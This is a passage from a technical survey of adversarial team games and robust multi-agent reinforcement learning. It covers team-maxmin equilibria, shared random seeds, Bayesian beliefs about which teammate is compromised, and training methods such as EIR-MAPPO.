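An adversary now chooses A or B at the same time as the defenders. The team scores 1 if the defenders choose the same letter and the adversary chooses the other, and 0 otherwise. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) works through the same game with the adversary's two moves relabelled.

Deterministic defenders can guarantee nothing. An adversary who knows that both will play A also plays A, and the team scores 0.

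If the defenders randomise separately and play A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the team's expected score is $pq$ when the adversary plays B and $(1-p)(1-q)$ when it plays A. Their best guarantee is

$$\max_{p,q}\;\min\{\,pq,\;(1-p)(1-q)\,\}=\tfrac14$$

If the two team members each flip a fair coin, both scores are ¼. No other choice of $p$ and $q$ can raise the smaller score above ¼, because the product of the two scores is $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16.

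If the defenders share a fair coin that the adversary cannot see, they can both play the letter it shows. The adversary then guesses wrong half the time, so the team is guaranteed ½ on average. No team can guarantee more, because an adversary that guesses by tossing its own fair coin limits every team to an average of at most ½.

The team can also get ½ without a shared coin if the adversary has to commit first. Suppose the adversary plays A with probability $z$ and the defenders know $z$. Both defenders play the letter the adversary is less likely to choose, which each can work out from $z$ without a signal, and they score $\max(z,1-z)$, which is at least ½. The minimax value is therefore ½ while the maximin value is ¼, even though every player can randomise freely. Frozen defenders commit first, so they get ¼.

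The regret proof of the minimax theorem fails for two defenders who randomise separately, because it requires a learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. These defenders score at most ¼ per round against best responses, while the best fixed pair of letters would have averaged at least ½ against the same responses. Their regret therefore grows by at least ¼ per round under any learning algorithm.

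Captured members don't have this problem, because their most damaging attack on a frozen team can be deterministic and they can agree on it in advance.

### The team-maxmin equilibrium

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the solution concept for such teams. With $d$ defenders who randomise independently, a *team-maxmin profile* is a set of strategies that solves

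$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_d}\;\min_{\alpha}\;V(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_d,\alpha)$$

A *team-maxmin equilibrium* adds a strategy for the adversary that completes a Nash equilibrium. In the two-defender game, all three players toss fair coins.

The adversary needs a single strategy that deters every defender from deviating, so the existence of such a strategy requires proof. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) proves that one always exists, including in many games with continuous actions. The proof can be read as applying the minimax theorem to an imaginary game. In this game, the team starts from a team-maxmin profile and proposes new strategies, but only one randomly picked defender adopts its new strategy while the others keep their old ones. The theorem applies because the payoff contains no products of the defenders' new strategies.

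If some proposal improved the guarantee in the imaginary game, the defenders could raise their guarantee in the real one by adopting their new strategies with a small probability $\epsilon$ each. The probability that two defenders switch at once would be of order $\epsilon^2$, which is negligible. But the profile already had the highest guarantee in the real game, so no proposal can help in the imaginary one. The adversary's optimal strategy there therefore leaves no single defender a profitable change.

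A team-maxmin equilibrium is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team. In any Nash equilibrium the adversary plays a best response, so the team receives the worst-case return of its strategies. A team-maxmin profile maximises this worst-case return.

Other equilibria can be much worse. In the two-defender game, if all three players choose A, the team scores 0. If one defender switches to B, the defenders mismatch and the team still scores 0. The adversary has no reason to switch either, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defenders could secure ¼ by each tossing a coin. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses a relabelled version of this game to show that the ratio between the team's scores in the best and worst equilibria can be infinite.

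The adversary's equilibrium strategy is weaker than it would be against a single player. When the adversary tosses a fair coin, each defender scores ¼ as long as the other also tosses a coin, but both would score ½ if they switched to A together. An equilibrium adversary is therefore a poor check on how much the team could still improve. It gives an upper bound of ½, twice what independent defenders can guarantee, so a team with a worst-case return of ¼ would look far from optimal even though it could not guarantee more.

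### Signals before and during play

A team can recover some of the loss if its members share information. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of device for doing this in games with several steps.

A *correlation device* draws one joint plan before play starts and tells each member its part. Farina compares this to a team that writes several joint plans on paper, seals them in envelopes and secretly picks one just before the game. The members need not talk at that moment if they can all seed a random number generator with the time from a common clock. The device lets the team mix joint plans in any proportions, so the minimax theorem holds again. The resulting solution is the *team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device*.

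A *communication device* also works during play. Members report what they observe to a mediator, which recommends actions based on all the reports. Since the members share one payoff, they have no reason to lie or to ignore the advice.

The difference matters if a third defender joins the two-defender game as a lookout. The adversary now chooses first, and only the lookout sees the choice. If the lookout can tell the others privately (a communication device), the team always scores 1. If the defenders share only a coin tossed beforehand (a correlation device), the lookout can't help, and the team can guarantee only ½. With neither device, it can guarantee only ¼. In general, a team never does worse with a communication device than with a correlation device, or with a correlation device than with none.

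Defenders can sometimes produce a shared signal by watching each other. Suppose they play the original game ten times and see each other's moves, while the adversary sees neither the moves nor the score. They toss separate coins in the first round and then both repeat the first defender's letter. This guarantees ¼ + 9 × ½ = 4.75 points, compared with 2.5 if they toss separate coins in every round and 5 if they share a secret coin. If the adversary also sees the moves, it can predict the repeated letter, and the defenders can guarantee no more than 2.5. Captured robots can often see their teammates well, so such signals offer little protection against them.

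### How much independence costs

Basilico and colleagues call the ratio between the guarantee with a correlation device and the guarantee without one the *price of uncorrelation*. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. In a one-shot game where each of $d$ defenders and the adversary has $m$ actions, the ratio is at most

$$m^{d-1}$$

Their paper writes the exponent as $n-2$ because $n$ counts the adversary too.

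The upper bound follows from converting the best correlated strategy, which guarantees $v$, into an independent one. The first defender plays each action as often as it would under the correlated strategy, and every other defender chooses uniformly among the actions it uses there. A joint action that had probability $P$ now has probability at least $P/m^{d-1}$. Since payoffs are never negative, the team is guaranteed at least $v/m^{d-1}$.

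The bound is tight. If the team scores 1 only when all defenders choose the same action as the adversary, a shared signal guarantees $1/m$ and independent draws guarantee $1/m^d$. The ratio of these guarantees is 2 for two defenders with two actions, as in the game above, and $5^8$, or 390,625, for nine defenders with five actions each.

Losses are typically much smaller in random games. Basilico and colleagues generated games with two to four defenders and found average ratios close to 1. With two defenders, the average settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. Celli and Gatti found the same pattern in random games with several steps. With two defenders and about 2,000 possible endings, a communication device was on average worth less than twice as much as a correlation device, although it can be worth more than 45 times as much in the worst case.

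Cooperative tasks often reward defenders only when their actions match exactly, which random payoffs rarely do. For example, ten robots have to gather at one place, and marines waste their fire if they shoot at different targets. Averages over random games may therefore understate how much real teams lose by randomising independently. Basilico and colleagues also tested the Bertrand oligopoly, a structured class of games in which firms compete on price, and found that correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

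### How hard the solutions are to compute

Defenders who can share more get a better guarantee, and that guarantee is easier to compute in the worst case. A problem is *FNP-hard* if solving it is at least as hard as finding a solution to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

| What the defenders share | Guarantee in the game with a lookout | Difficulty of finding the best strategy |
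|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ¼ | FNP-hard, even in one-shot games |
| A random signal before play | ½ | Linear programming in one-shot games; FNP-hard in games with several steps |
| Private messages during play | 1 | Polynomial in the size of the game tree |

The linear program is still large, because its size grows with the number of joint actions and hence exponentially with the number of defenders.

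Even approximating the team-maxmin value is hard. Basilico and colleagues cite an earlier result that rules out efficient approximation to within $3/m^2$, even with two defenders and payoffs of 0 and 1. They also analyse a method that tries every combination of simple mixed strategies. For two defenders with ten actions each, it would need more than $2^{87}$ attempts to come within 0.1 of the true value. A general-purpose optimiser did better in practice: with an hour per game, it usually found the exact solution for two defenders with up to 15 actions, and good approximations for much larger games.

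A faster method uses linear programming to improve one defender's strategy at a time while the others keep theirs. With two defenders, its results came very close to the optimiser's. However, Basilico and colleagues prove that if the defenders start from deterministic strategies, the method can end with none of the guarantee the team could achieve. For example, it can't leave the equilibrium in which everyone chooses A, because no defender can improve the result alone.

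Finding any one Nash equilibrium is easier but still hard. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) proves that approximating one is complete for the complexity class CLS. That proof relied on teams with many members, and *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends the result to two defenders and one adversary. According to *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026), the problem remains hard even when the payoffs of a three-player game are sums over pairs of players.

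*The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) explains that, in practice, such results mean we should not expect an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. With such an algorithm, each extra decimal place of accuracy would add little running time. The results do not rule out algorithms that are polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, which can be fast if a rough answer is enough.

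### Adversarial team Markov games

*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm of this kind for games with many steps. An *adversarial team Markov game* has a finite set of states, $d$ team members, one adversary and a discount factor. At each step the adversary receives $r(s,\mathbf a,b)$, where $s$ is the state, $\mathbf a$ is the team's joint action and $b$ is the adversary's action. Each team member receives $-r/d$. Every player sees the current state, and its policy assigns probabilities to its actions based only on that state.

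In each iteration of their algorithm, IPGMax, the adversary plays a best response to the team's current policy, and then each team member separately takes a small gradient step that improves the return against that response. After many iterations, the algorithm picks one of the team policies it has produced, for example at random. A linear program then constructs an adversary policy that completes an approximate Nash equilibrium. The adversary's last best response would not always work because, as in the one-shot game, it might leave some team member with a profitable deviation.

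The running time is polynomial in the number of states, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $1/\epsilon$ and the sum of the members' individual action counts, so ten members with five actions each contribute only 50. Kalogiannis and colleagues assume that an outside routine can simulate the adversary's problem efficiently, and the running time does not include that simulation.

Polynomial does not mean practical here. The prescribed number of repetitions is

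$$T=\frac{512\,S^8D^4\big(\sum_k A_k+B\big)^4}{\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^{12}}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A_k$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions of member $k$ and the adversary, and $D$ is a factor of at least 1 that depends on how often play reaches each state. With two states, two defenders, two actions per player, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is more than $10^{24}$ repetitions. The method may need far fewer in practice.

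IPGMax also requires the rewards and transition probabilities for its linear program. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes this requirement. In its algorithm, ISPNG, each player learns from sample episodes in which it sees only the state and its own reward. ISPNG describes the adversary's policy by how often the adversary takes each action in each state, and adds a small penalty on the squares of these frequencies. The adversary then has exactly one best response, so the team's objective has a well-defined gradient and the linear program is unnecessary. The numbers of samples and updates are both polynomial in the same quantities as before. The players hardly need to communicate, but they have to take turns updating their policies.

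Both algorithms are guaranteed to find only a Nash equilibrium, where the team's return may be far below the best it can guarantee. For example, IPGMax can get stuck at such an equilibrium in the two-defender game, treated as a Markov game with a single state. If both defenders start by always choosing A, the adversary responds with A. The team's return against that response is $(1-p)(1-q)$, whose gradient is zero at $p=q=1$. Neither defender changes its policy, so the algorithm stays at an equilibrium where the team's return is 0. If the defenders start at $p=q=0.9$ instead, small steps lead towards the fair coins, which give the team its best guarantee of ¼. Randomised starts help in this game, but the theorems do not establish that they help in every game.

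Designers may therefore need several training runs from different starting points, of which they keep the team with the highest worst-case return.

The papers on team games also assume that everyone knows who the adversary is. The opponent is a separate player from the start, and the team chooses its strategies against that opponent alone. In the action-adversarial Dec-POMDP, however, the same policies have to work in every threat scenario.

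### When the adversary knows the seed

Designers could give a team a correlation device by storing the same random seed in every member before deployment. Each member then uses the same generator to produce the same sequence of pseudorandom numbers from the seed, without sending any messages. The two defenders could thus raise their guarantee from ¼ to ½ against an outsider who does not know the seed.

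An adversary that captures a teammate carrying the shared seed can compute every shared draw in advance. In the two-defender game, it always plays the letter that the defenders are about to choose, and the team scores 0. The defenders would do better without a shared seed, because independent coins keep each defender's draws private and guarantee a score of ¼.

If an attacker might have obtained the seed with probability $\lambda$, a team using a shared coin earns $(1-\lambda)/2$ on average in the worst case. This is better than using independent coins only if $\lambda$ is below ½. A shared coin may be reasonable against an eavesdropper, but $\lambda$ is 1 when the adversary takes over a member that stores the seed. Seeding from a common clock doesn't help, because the captured member can read the clock and knows the rule for turning the time into a seed.

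The seed is safe if only the actual defenders hold it. If designers know in advance which member is vulnerable, they can withhold the seed from that member. Otherwise, they could give each group of members that might remain its own seed. If the adversary can take any two of ten robots, there are 45 such groups of eight, and each robot would hold the seeds of the 36 groups it belongs to. But the defenders would have to agree on which two robots the adversary controls to pick the right seed during an attack.

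## Not knowing which teammate is compromised

Even defenders who share no seed have to decide which teammates to trust. Li and colleagues model this problem as a Bayesian game, which makes uncertainty about teammates part of the game.

### Types and beliefs

In 1967 John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games whose players lack information about one another. An imaginary player called nature first draws a *type* for every player from a known probability distribution, the *prior*. Each player then plays knowing only its own type. In Li and colleagues' game, an agent's type is the 0 or 1 that the threat scenario $\phi$ assigns to it. The adversary knows the whole scenario, while a defender knows only that it is not compromised itself. Kazari and Dán instead use types to represent the attacker's unknown objective.

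A defender's *belief* $b^i$ gives the probability of each scenario in the light of the defender's history $h^i$. Bayes' rule computes it from the prior $p(\phi)$ and from how likely the history would be in each scenario:

$$b^i(\phi)=p(\phi\mid h^i)=\frac{p(h^i\mid\phi)\,p(\phi)}{\sum_{\phi'}p(h^i\mid\phi')\,p(\phi')}$$

In their experiments, Li and colleagues give the scenario without an attack a prior probability of 0.5 and divide the rest equally among the $N$ agents, so each marine in a team of four has a 0.125 probability of being compromised. A defending marine can rule itself out, which raises that probability to 1/7 for each of its three teammates. Suppose the trained policy steps away from the battle 10% of the time and the adversarial policy does so 80% of the time. If the defender sees a teammate step away once, and nothing else it sees is informative, the probability that this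 teammate is compromised rises to 4/7. A second step away raises it to 32/35, or about 91%.

### Two equilibria

Li and colleagues define two solutions, which differ in the probabilities that the defenders use to weigh the scenarios. In an *ex ante* equilibrium they use the prior:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{\phi\sim p(\phi)}\Big[\min_{\pi_\alpha}V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s,\phi)\Big]$$

In an *ex interim* equilibrium they use the belief that their history supports:

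$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{\phi\sim p(\phi\mid h)}\Big[\min_{\pi_\alpha}V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s,\phi)\Big]$$

The formulas are written for the team as a whole, but both definitions require only that each defender's policy be optimal given the others'. Li and colleagues interpret most earlier work on compromised teammates as seeking the ex ante solution. They object that a loyal teammate and a compromised one require different behaviour, and a policy that is best on average may suit neither.

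Both equilibria exist, according to a proof based on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a non-empty, closed, convex subset of that set. If the rule also satisfies a continuity condition, at least one point belongs to its own assigned subset. In this proof, each point is a list of policies, one per defender. The rule assigns to it all the lists in which each defender's policy is a best response to the other defenders' policies in the original list, assuming the worst-case adversary. A list that belongs to its own assigned subset is therefore an equilibrium.

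The main step is to show that the best responses form a convex set. Li and colleagues adapt a 2011 proof for games with uncertain rewards and transitions by treating the adversary as another source of uncertainty in the transitions. If the value of later play is held fixed, a defender's worst-case value is then the minimum of several linear functions of its action probabilities. This minimum is concave, so averaging the probabilities of two best responses produces another best response.

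Kakutani's theorem still applies when teammates randomise independently, although the minimax theorem does not. It requires the set of lists of individual policies to be convex, which is true even when the set of joint strategies is not convex. The conclusion is weaker, however, because the equilibrium can be as bad for the team as the one where everyone plays A in the two-defender game.

The version of the theorem that Li and colleagues quote also applies only to policies described by finitely many numbers. This covers episodes of limited length, but a policy that acts on histories of any length has infinitely many probabilities to specify, so a more general theorem is needed.

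### What a belief adds to a history

Li and colleagues claim that the ex interim policy *weakly dominates* the ex ante policy as time goes to infinity, meaning it does at least as well in every scenario. In their proof, Bayes' rule makes the belief converge to the true scenario, provided there are finitely many scenarios and the prior rules none out. From then on, the ex interim policy maximises the return in that scenario, whereas the ex ante policy still maximises an average over all scenarios.

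The claim is puzzling because, once the prior and everyone's policies are fixed, a defender's history and role determine its belief. Any policy that uses both the history and the belief can therefore be rewritten to use the history alone, and the ex ante policy in the definition already depends on the history.

An ordinary ex ante plan would even make the same choices. Suppose the adversary and the other defenders keep their policies. Let $P(h)$ be the probability that a defender has history $h$ at a given step, and $U(\phi,h)$ the team's expected return if the scenario is $\phi$. The expected return under the prior is

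$$\sum_h P(h)\sum_\phi p(\phi\mid h)\,U(\phi,h)$$

If the defender could raise the inner sum after a history with positive probability, doing so would also raise the total. A plan that is best under the prior is therefore also best under the updated belief after every such history. The two criteria can differ only after histories with zero probability, where Bayes' rule does not define a belief.

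The explanation is in the appendix, where the ex ante solution has a prior that is "never updated". A defender using this solution remembers that a teammate has betrayed it but still assigns that teammate the same probability of being loyal. In the usual game-theoretic sense, however, an ex ante plan can include instructions such as "stop relying on a teammate that betrays you". The dominance claim therefore compares defenders that update their beliefs with defenders that are not allowed to.

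### The adversary that waits

A two-round game shows the difference and what an adversary can gain by hiding. A defender has one teammate, which is compromised with probability 0.3. In each round the defender either relies on the teammate or acts alone. If it relies on the teammate, it sees afterwards whether the teammate betrayed it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on a teammate that cooperates | 10 | 50 |
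| Rely on a teammate that betrays | 0 | 0 |
| Act alone | 4 | 20 |

A defender that never updates its prior always relies on its teammate, even after a betrayal, because 0.7 × 50 = 35 is more than 20. It earns 60 with a loyal teammate and may earn nothing with a compromised one, so it guarantees an average of 0.7 × 60 = 42.

A defender that relies on its teammate until the teammate betrays it does better. If a compromised teammate betrays it in round 1, the defender acts alone in round 2 and earns 20, which brings the average to 42 + 0.3 × 20 = 48. But the adversary can cooperate in round 1 and betray in round 2. The team then earns 10 in the compromised case, and the average falls to 42 + 0.3 × 10 = 45. The adversary therefore waits, so the policy guarantees an average of 45.

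No policy guarantees more than 45 in this game. A defender that knew the teammate's type would average 49.2, because with a compromised teammate it would act alone in both rounds and earn 24. The improvement from 42 to 45 comes from reacting to the history, which an ordinary ex ante plan can also do.

Against the waiting adversary, the defender's belief does not change in round 1, because a loyal teammate and a compromised one both cooperate. The probability of compromise is still 0.3 when the important round begins, so relying on the teammate is still the right choice.

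The defender's belief is sure to converge to the true scenario only if the prior rules no scenario out and the scenarios produce different observations. Li and colleagues do not include the second condition, and without it more time may not help. Suppose two robots have nothing at stake until an emergency, which has a 1% chance of starting each day and then has the payoffs of round 2. A compromised robot loses nothing by cooperating until that day. However long the emergency takes to start, the defender still believes that its teammate is compromised with probability 0.3, relies on it and earns 0. It would have earned 20 by acting alone, so the ex interim policy is not the best one for the true scenario, although the proof requires it to be. The policy also has no advantage over that of a defender that never updates, since both defenders hold the same belief.

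Sun and Wang's lower bound arises from the same difficulty. Their planner has no prior and is not designed to identify the compromised members.

Hiding has a drawback for the adversary, because the team earns more while the compromised member cooperates. In the two-round game, an adversary that waits gives the team 10 in round 1 but denies it the 20 it would have earned alone in round 2. If round 2 had the same payoffs as round 1, waiting would still give the team 10 but deny it only 4, so the adversary would betray at once. Waiting suits tasks where the stakes rise sharply, such as holding a formation at one particular moment.

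Even when the evidence identifies the adversary, it may come too late to help, for example after a marine has died. The StarCraft experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% as much as an immediate one. A comparison as time goes to infinity therefore concerns rewards that barely affect the objective.

### When the belief does not settle the choice

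If the chance of compromise in the two-round game is 0.7 instead of 0.3, relying until betrayed guarantees 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, and always acting alone guarantees 24. The defender can guarantee 27.5 by relying on the teammate in round 1 and, if the teammate cooperates, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to rely on it again in round 2.

At equilibrium the adversary randomises too. A compromised teammate waits with a probability of about 0.64, so after a cooperative first round the defender believes with probability 0.6 that its teammate is compromised. Relying on the teammate then earns 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average, the same as acting alone, so every choice in round 2 is optimal given this belief. But only the coin toss guarantees 27.5. Always relying would guarantee 25, and always acting alone would guarantee 23. A defender can therefore hold the correct equilibrium belief, act optimally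 on it and still have a poor worst-case return, just as "always left" is a best response to a fair coin in the door game.

Not knowing whether a teammate is compromised gives the defender a reason to randomise. Sun and Wang prove that if the attacker sees the team's planned action before replacing its own part, some deterministic policy has the highest worst-case return. But they define that return for one fixed group of compromised members, although the planner does not know which group it is. A defender that averages over loyal and compromised teammates may have to randomise even against such an attacker, because the attacker must decide, before the defender makes its random choice, whether to wait.

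### The robust Harsanyi–Bellman equation

To compute an ex interim policy, Li and colleagues extend an equation that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used in 2015 for *ad hoc coordination*, in which agents work with unfamiliar partners who share their goals. The robust version adds an adversary with the opposite goal. Let $\mathbf a$ be the joint action that the trained policies choose and $\hat{\mathbf a}$ the joint action after the adversary has replaced its members' part. The value of $\mathbf a$ to defender $i$ is

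$$Q^i(s,\mathbf a,b^i)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi_\alpha}\sum_{\phi}b^i(\phi)\sum_{\hat{\mathbf a}}P(\hat{\mathbf a}\mid\mathbf a,\pi_\alpha,\phi)\sum_{s'}T(s,\hat{\mathbf a},s')\Big[R(s,\hat{\mathbf a})+\gamma\sum_{\mathbf a'}\pi(\mathbf a'\mid\mathbf h',b')\,Q^i(s',\mathbf a',b'^i)\Big]$$

The outer sum weights each scenario by the defender's current belief. Within each scenario, the equation replaces the compromised members' actions, then adds the reward to the discounted value of continuing from the next state. That value depends on the updated belief $b'$, so the value of an action that exposes a compromised teammate includes the benefit of the better decisions it allows later.

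One can insert any estimate of $Q$ on the right-hand side and take the result as the new estimate. Li and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in Shapley's method for stochastic games, so the estimates converge. The proof assumes that defenders update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that there are finitely many states, actions and beliefs. In a long game the beliefs can take very many values, so practical algorithms have to approximate.

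### Training with a belief network

Li and colleagues' algorithm, EIR-MAPPO (*ex interim* robust MAPPO), adds an adversary and a *belief network* to MAPPO. The belief network is recurrent and uses a defender's observations so far to estimate the probability that each agent is compromised. A deployed defender needs this network because it cannot apply Bayes' rule without knowing how likely its teammates and the adversary are to take each action.

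Training repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm draws a scenario from the prior.
2. The agents play an episode. Each defender's policy receives the current output of its belief network, and the adversary, which knows the scenario, controls the compromised member if there is one.
3. The adversary's policy takes a step that lowers the team's return.
4. In every fifth round (every tenth in the simplest task), the defenders' policies take a step that raises the return. The critic learns to predict returns better, and the belief network learns from the true scenario, which the simulator knows.

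A member's policy learns only from episodes in which it controls that member, and the adversary's policy learns only from episodes in which the adversary has taken over that member.

The adversary learns faster than the defenders so that it stays close to a best response as they slowly change. Li and colleagues prove that such a scheme converges with probability 1 to an ex interim equilibrium, under strong conditions. Both learning rates must shrink towards zero, though not too quickly, and the defenders' rate must become negligible compared with the adversary's. The proof also assumes that there is an equilibrium to which learning returns from any starting point, which is most of what a convergence proof should establish. They acknowledge that proving convergence from any starting point in a limited number of samples, without such restrictive assumptions, is an open problem.

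The experiments do not meet these conditions. When Li and colleagues gave the adversary a higher learning rate, its training could become unstable, so they used fixed, equal rates and updated the adversary more often. They argue that this is consistent with the proof, but fixed rates do not shrink, and making five or ten adversary updates per defender update does not make the defenders' rate negligible. The theorem therefore motivates the algorithm but does not apply to the teams they trained.

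### Three tasks and several threats

Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO on three tasks:

- In the button game of Han and colleagues, two agents play 100 rounds. Partners who coordinate perfectly can score in every round, whereas a defender with a hostile partner can guarantee only 50 points on average, by pressing buttons at random.
- In *Level-Based Foraging*, four agents gather food on a 12-by-12 grid. Agents and food have levels, and the agents have to cooperate to collect everything.
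- The StarCraft map is 4m vs 3m.

All three tasks used the same protocol, with five random seeds and a new adversary for each member. This makes 10 attacks per method in the button game and 20 in each of the other tasks. The belief networks stayed frozen along with the policies. The other methods were MADDPG, M3DDPG, ordinary MAPPO, a method designed for false observations called RMAAC, and EAR-MAPPO, which trains against adversaries but has no belief network. Another team, "True Type", was told which member was compromised.

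Under these attacks, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest achievable reward in all three tasks, which Li and colleagues put at 50, 1 and 20. It matched True Type, and without an attack it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO. In one StarCraft episode, the EIR-MAPPO team pulled back two badly hurt marines, moved a healthy one forward to shield them, and concentrated its fire. The EAR-MAPPO team had learned some kiting but left its weakest marine exposed.

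The researchers also replaced one member's actions with random ones, added hostile noise of three different strengths to one member's observations, and transferred adversaries trained against other methods. Averaged over all the threats, EIR-MAPPO's reward was higher than that of the other methods by 5.81% in the button game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. Li and colleagues do not explain whether the comparison is with the best of the other methods or with their average. These figures also mix mild and severe threats, so they are weaker evidence about the worst case than the results against newly trained adversaries.

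EIR-MAPPO withstood noisy observations although it had never trained with them. This fits the earlier point that false observations do harm only through the actions they lead to. RMAAC withstood the noise it was designed for but not the takeover of a teammate.

The comparison between EIR-MAPPO and EAR-MAPPO is meant to isolate the effect of the belief, but the two methods also differ in memory. The published settings list a feed-forward policy network for both, and only the belief network is recurrent, so only EIR-MAPPO can use information from earlier steps. Some of the gain attributed to the ex interim equilibrium may therefore come from memory. A fairer test would give EAR-MAPPO a recurrent policy network of similar size.

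The belief network might still do better in such a test. Both methods could in principle represent the same behaviour, but a recurrent policy would have to learn from rewards alone that a deserting marine is hostile, whereas the belief network is trained on the correct answer in every episode. If so, its advantage would come from easier learning rather than a better solution concept.

These teams matched True Type even though each new adversary trained against the belief network and could have learned to deceive it, which is good evidence that not knowing the scenario hurt them little. But the tasks may give an adversary little reason to delay its attack. In the button game, the team earns 1 point for every round of cooperation and half a point per round after the adversary is exposed, so the adversary loses more than it gains by waiting a round. In StarCraft, a compromised marine that cooperates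 for a while helps kill the enemies the adversary needs alive. The adversaries' learning algorithm may also have missed attacks that require long preparation.

The experimenters switched off collisions in the foraging task because an adversary could otherwise block its teammates and halt the task permanently. They wanted attacks that mislead the other agents rather than obstruct them. In a real warehouse, a compromised robot could still block an aisle, and correctly identifying that robot would not be enough to clear the aisle.

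### Up to *k* corrupted agents with separate rewards

*Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* allows the attacker to take over up to $k$ of the $n$ agents, rather than only one. The agents also need not share a reward, so the game is general-sum.

When defenders have separate rewards, harm must be judged for each one, because the attack that is worst for one can benefit another. Suppose three delivery robots belong to competing firms, and an attacker captures one and blocks a street with it. This delays the second robot and sends extra customers to the third. The firms share no single team return that the attack lowers, so the argument that the defenders' game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game no longer applies.

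For this setting, the paper introduces the *adversarially robust Nash equilibrium*, in which agents choose policies that account for possible corruption, and proves that one exists in general-sum Markov games. It also gives two methods to search for one. The first, a model-based proof of concept, provably converges under standard assumptions. The second, Adversarially Robust Training (ART), is the practical method, in which agents learn independently by stochastic gradient descent ascent, using noisy gradient estimates. The convergence proof does not apply to ART, but in experiments on cooperative and mixed cooperative-competitive tasks, ART made agents more resilient to adversarial behaviour.

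Agents in Markov games often use policies that depend only on the current state. If the state does not record past betrayals, such agents cannot learn from them. In the two-round game with a 0.3 chance of compromise, such a defender can guarantee only 42, by always relying on its teammate.

If the attacker chooses its targets, a designer might drop the prior and compare policies by their worst-case return. In the two-round game, always acting alone earns 24 whatever the teammate's type, while relying on the teammate until betrayed can earn as little as 10, so this criterion favours acting alone. However, when the teammate is loyal, acting alone earns 36 points less than relying on it would.

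## Training a team for the worst case

Engineers usually build robust teams with *max-min training*, in which the defenders learn against adversaries that are also learning to hurt their performance. The method is simple for one threat scenario, but with many it becomes unreliable and requires much more computation. Much of the research is on how to avoid these problems.

### The max-min loop

Let $\theta$ be the defenders' parameters, $\omega$ the adversary's, and $V(\theta,\omega)$ the team's expected return in a given scenario $\phi$. Training repeats these steps:

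1. The teams play episodes with the current $\theta$ and $\omega$.
2. The adversary takes a step that lowers the return, $\omega\leftarrow\omega-\beta\,\nabla_\omega V$.
3. Steps 1 and 2 repeat until the adversary stops improving.
4. The defenders take one step that raises the return, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta V$.

Here $\beta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The algorithm can estimate both gradients from the episodes alone. For the defenders,

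$$\nabla_\theta V=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t G_t\sum_{i:\,\phi^i=0}\nabla_\theta\log\pi^i_\theta(a^i_t\mid h^i_t)\Big]$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards. An update in this direction makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. The adversary's gradient has the same form, with the inner sum over the compromised members, and the minus sign in step 2 makes actions more likely if low returns followed.

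The defenders want to raise their worst-case return, $W(\theta)=\min_\omega V(\theta,\omega)$. If $V$ is smooth and a single attack $\omega^*$ is the worst, then

$$\nabla W(\theta)=\nabla_\theta V(\theta,\omega^*)$$

The defenders can therefore treat the adversary's best response as fixed while they compute their own step. If the attack is not a best response, that step can move them in the wrong direction.

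Suppose a defender relies on a teammate with probability $p$. The team's return is $10p$ under one attack and $6(1-p)$ under another. At $p=0.5$ these returns are 5 and 3, so a fully trained adversary uses the second attack, and the defender should lower $p$. If the adversary is only partly trained and still uses the first attack, the defender raises $p$ instead. Raising $p$ to 0.6 increases the return against the first attack from 5 to 6 but lowers the worst-case return from 3 to 2.4. The worst-case return is highest at $p=0.375$, which guarantees the team 3.75.

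Training the adversary nearly to convergence takes a lot of computation. If it needs 100 updates for every defender update, about 99% of all updates go to the adversary. Engineers therefore usually continue training the previous adversary instead of starting again, and stop early, as in EIR-MAPPO. But an adversary that starts from its old attack may stay near it and miss a more damaging one, which is how training ends in the local solutions described earlier.

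### One adversary for every scenario

With many scenarios, the loop needs a good adversary for each. M3DDPG, from 2019, avoids training any. When it evaluates one agent's action $a_i$, it shifts the action of every other agent $j$ by one small step that lowers the critic's estimate:

$$\hat a_j=a_j-\varepsilon\,\nabla_{a_j}Q(s,\mathbf a)$$

This takes little more computation than ordinary training, but the step size $\varepsilon$ has to stay small. In the comparison in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, a large $\varepsilon$ prevented cooperative teams from learning at all, because the critic could no longer evaluate the current state accurately. The final values were 0.003 in StarCraft and 0.001 in the rendezvous task.

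ERNIE, a 2023 method by Bukharin and colleagues, limits an agent's reactions to small disturbances by searching for the small change in its observation that alters its policy most, and penalising how much the policy changes. A teammate that walks across the map changes the observation by much more than the small changes covered by this search.

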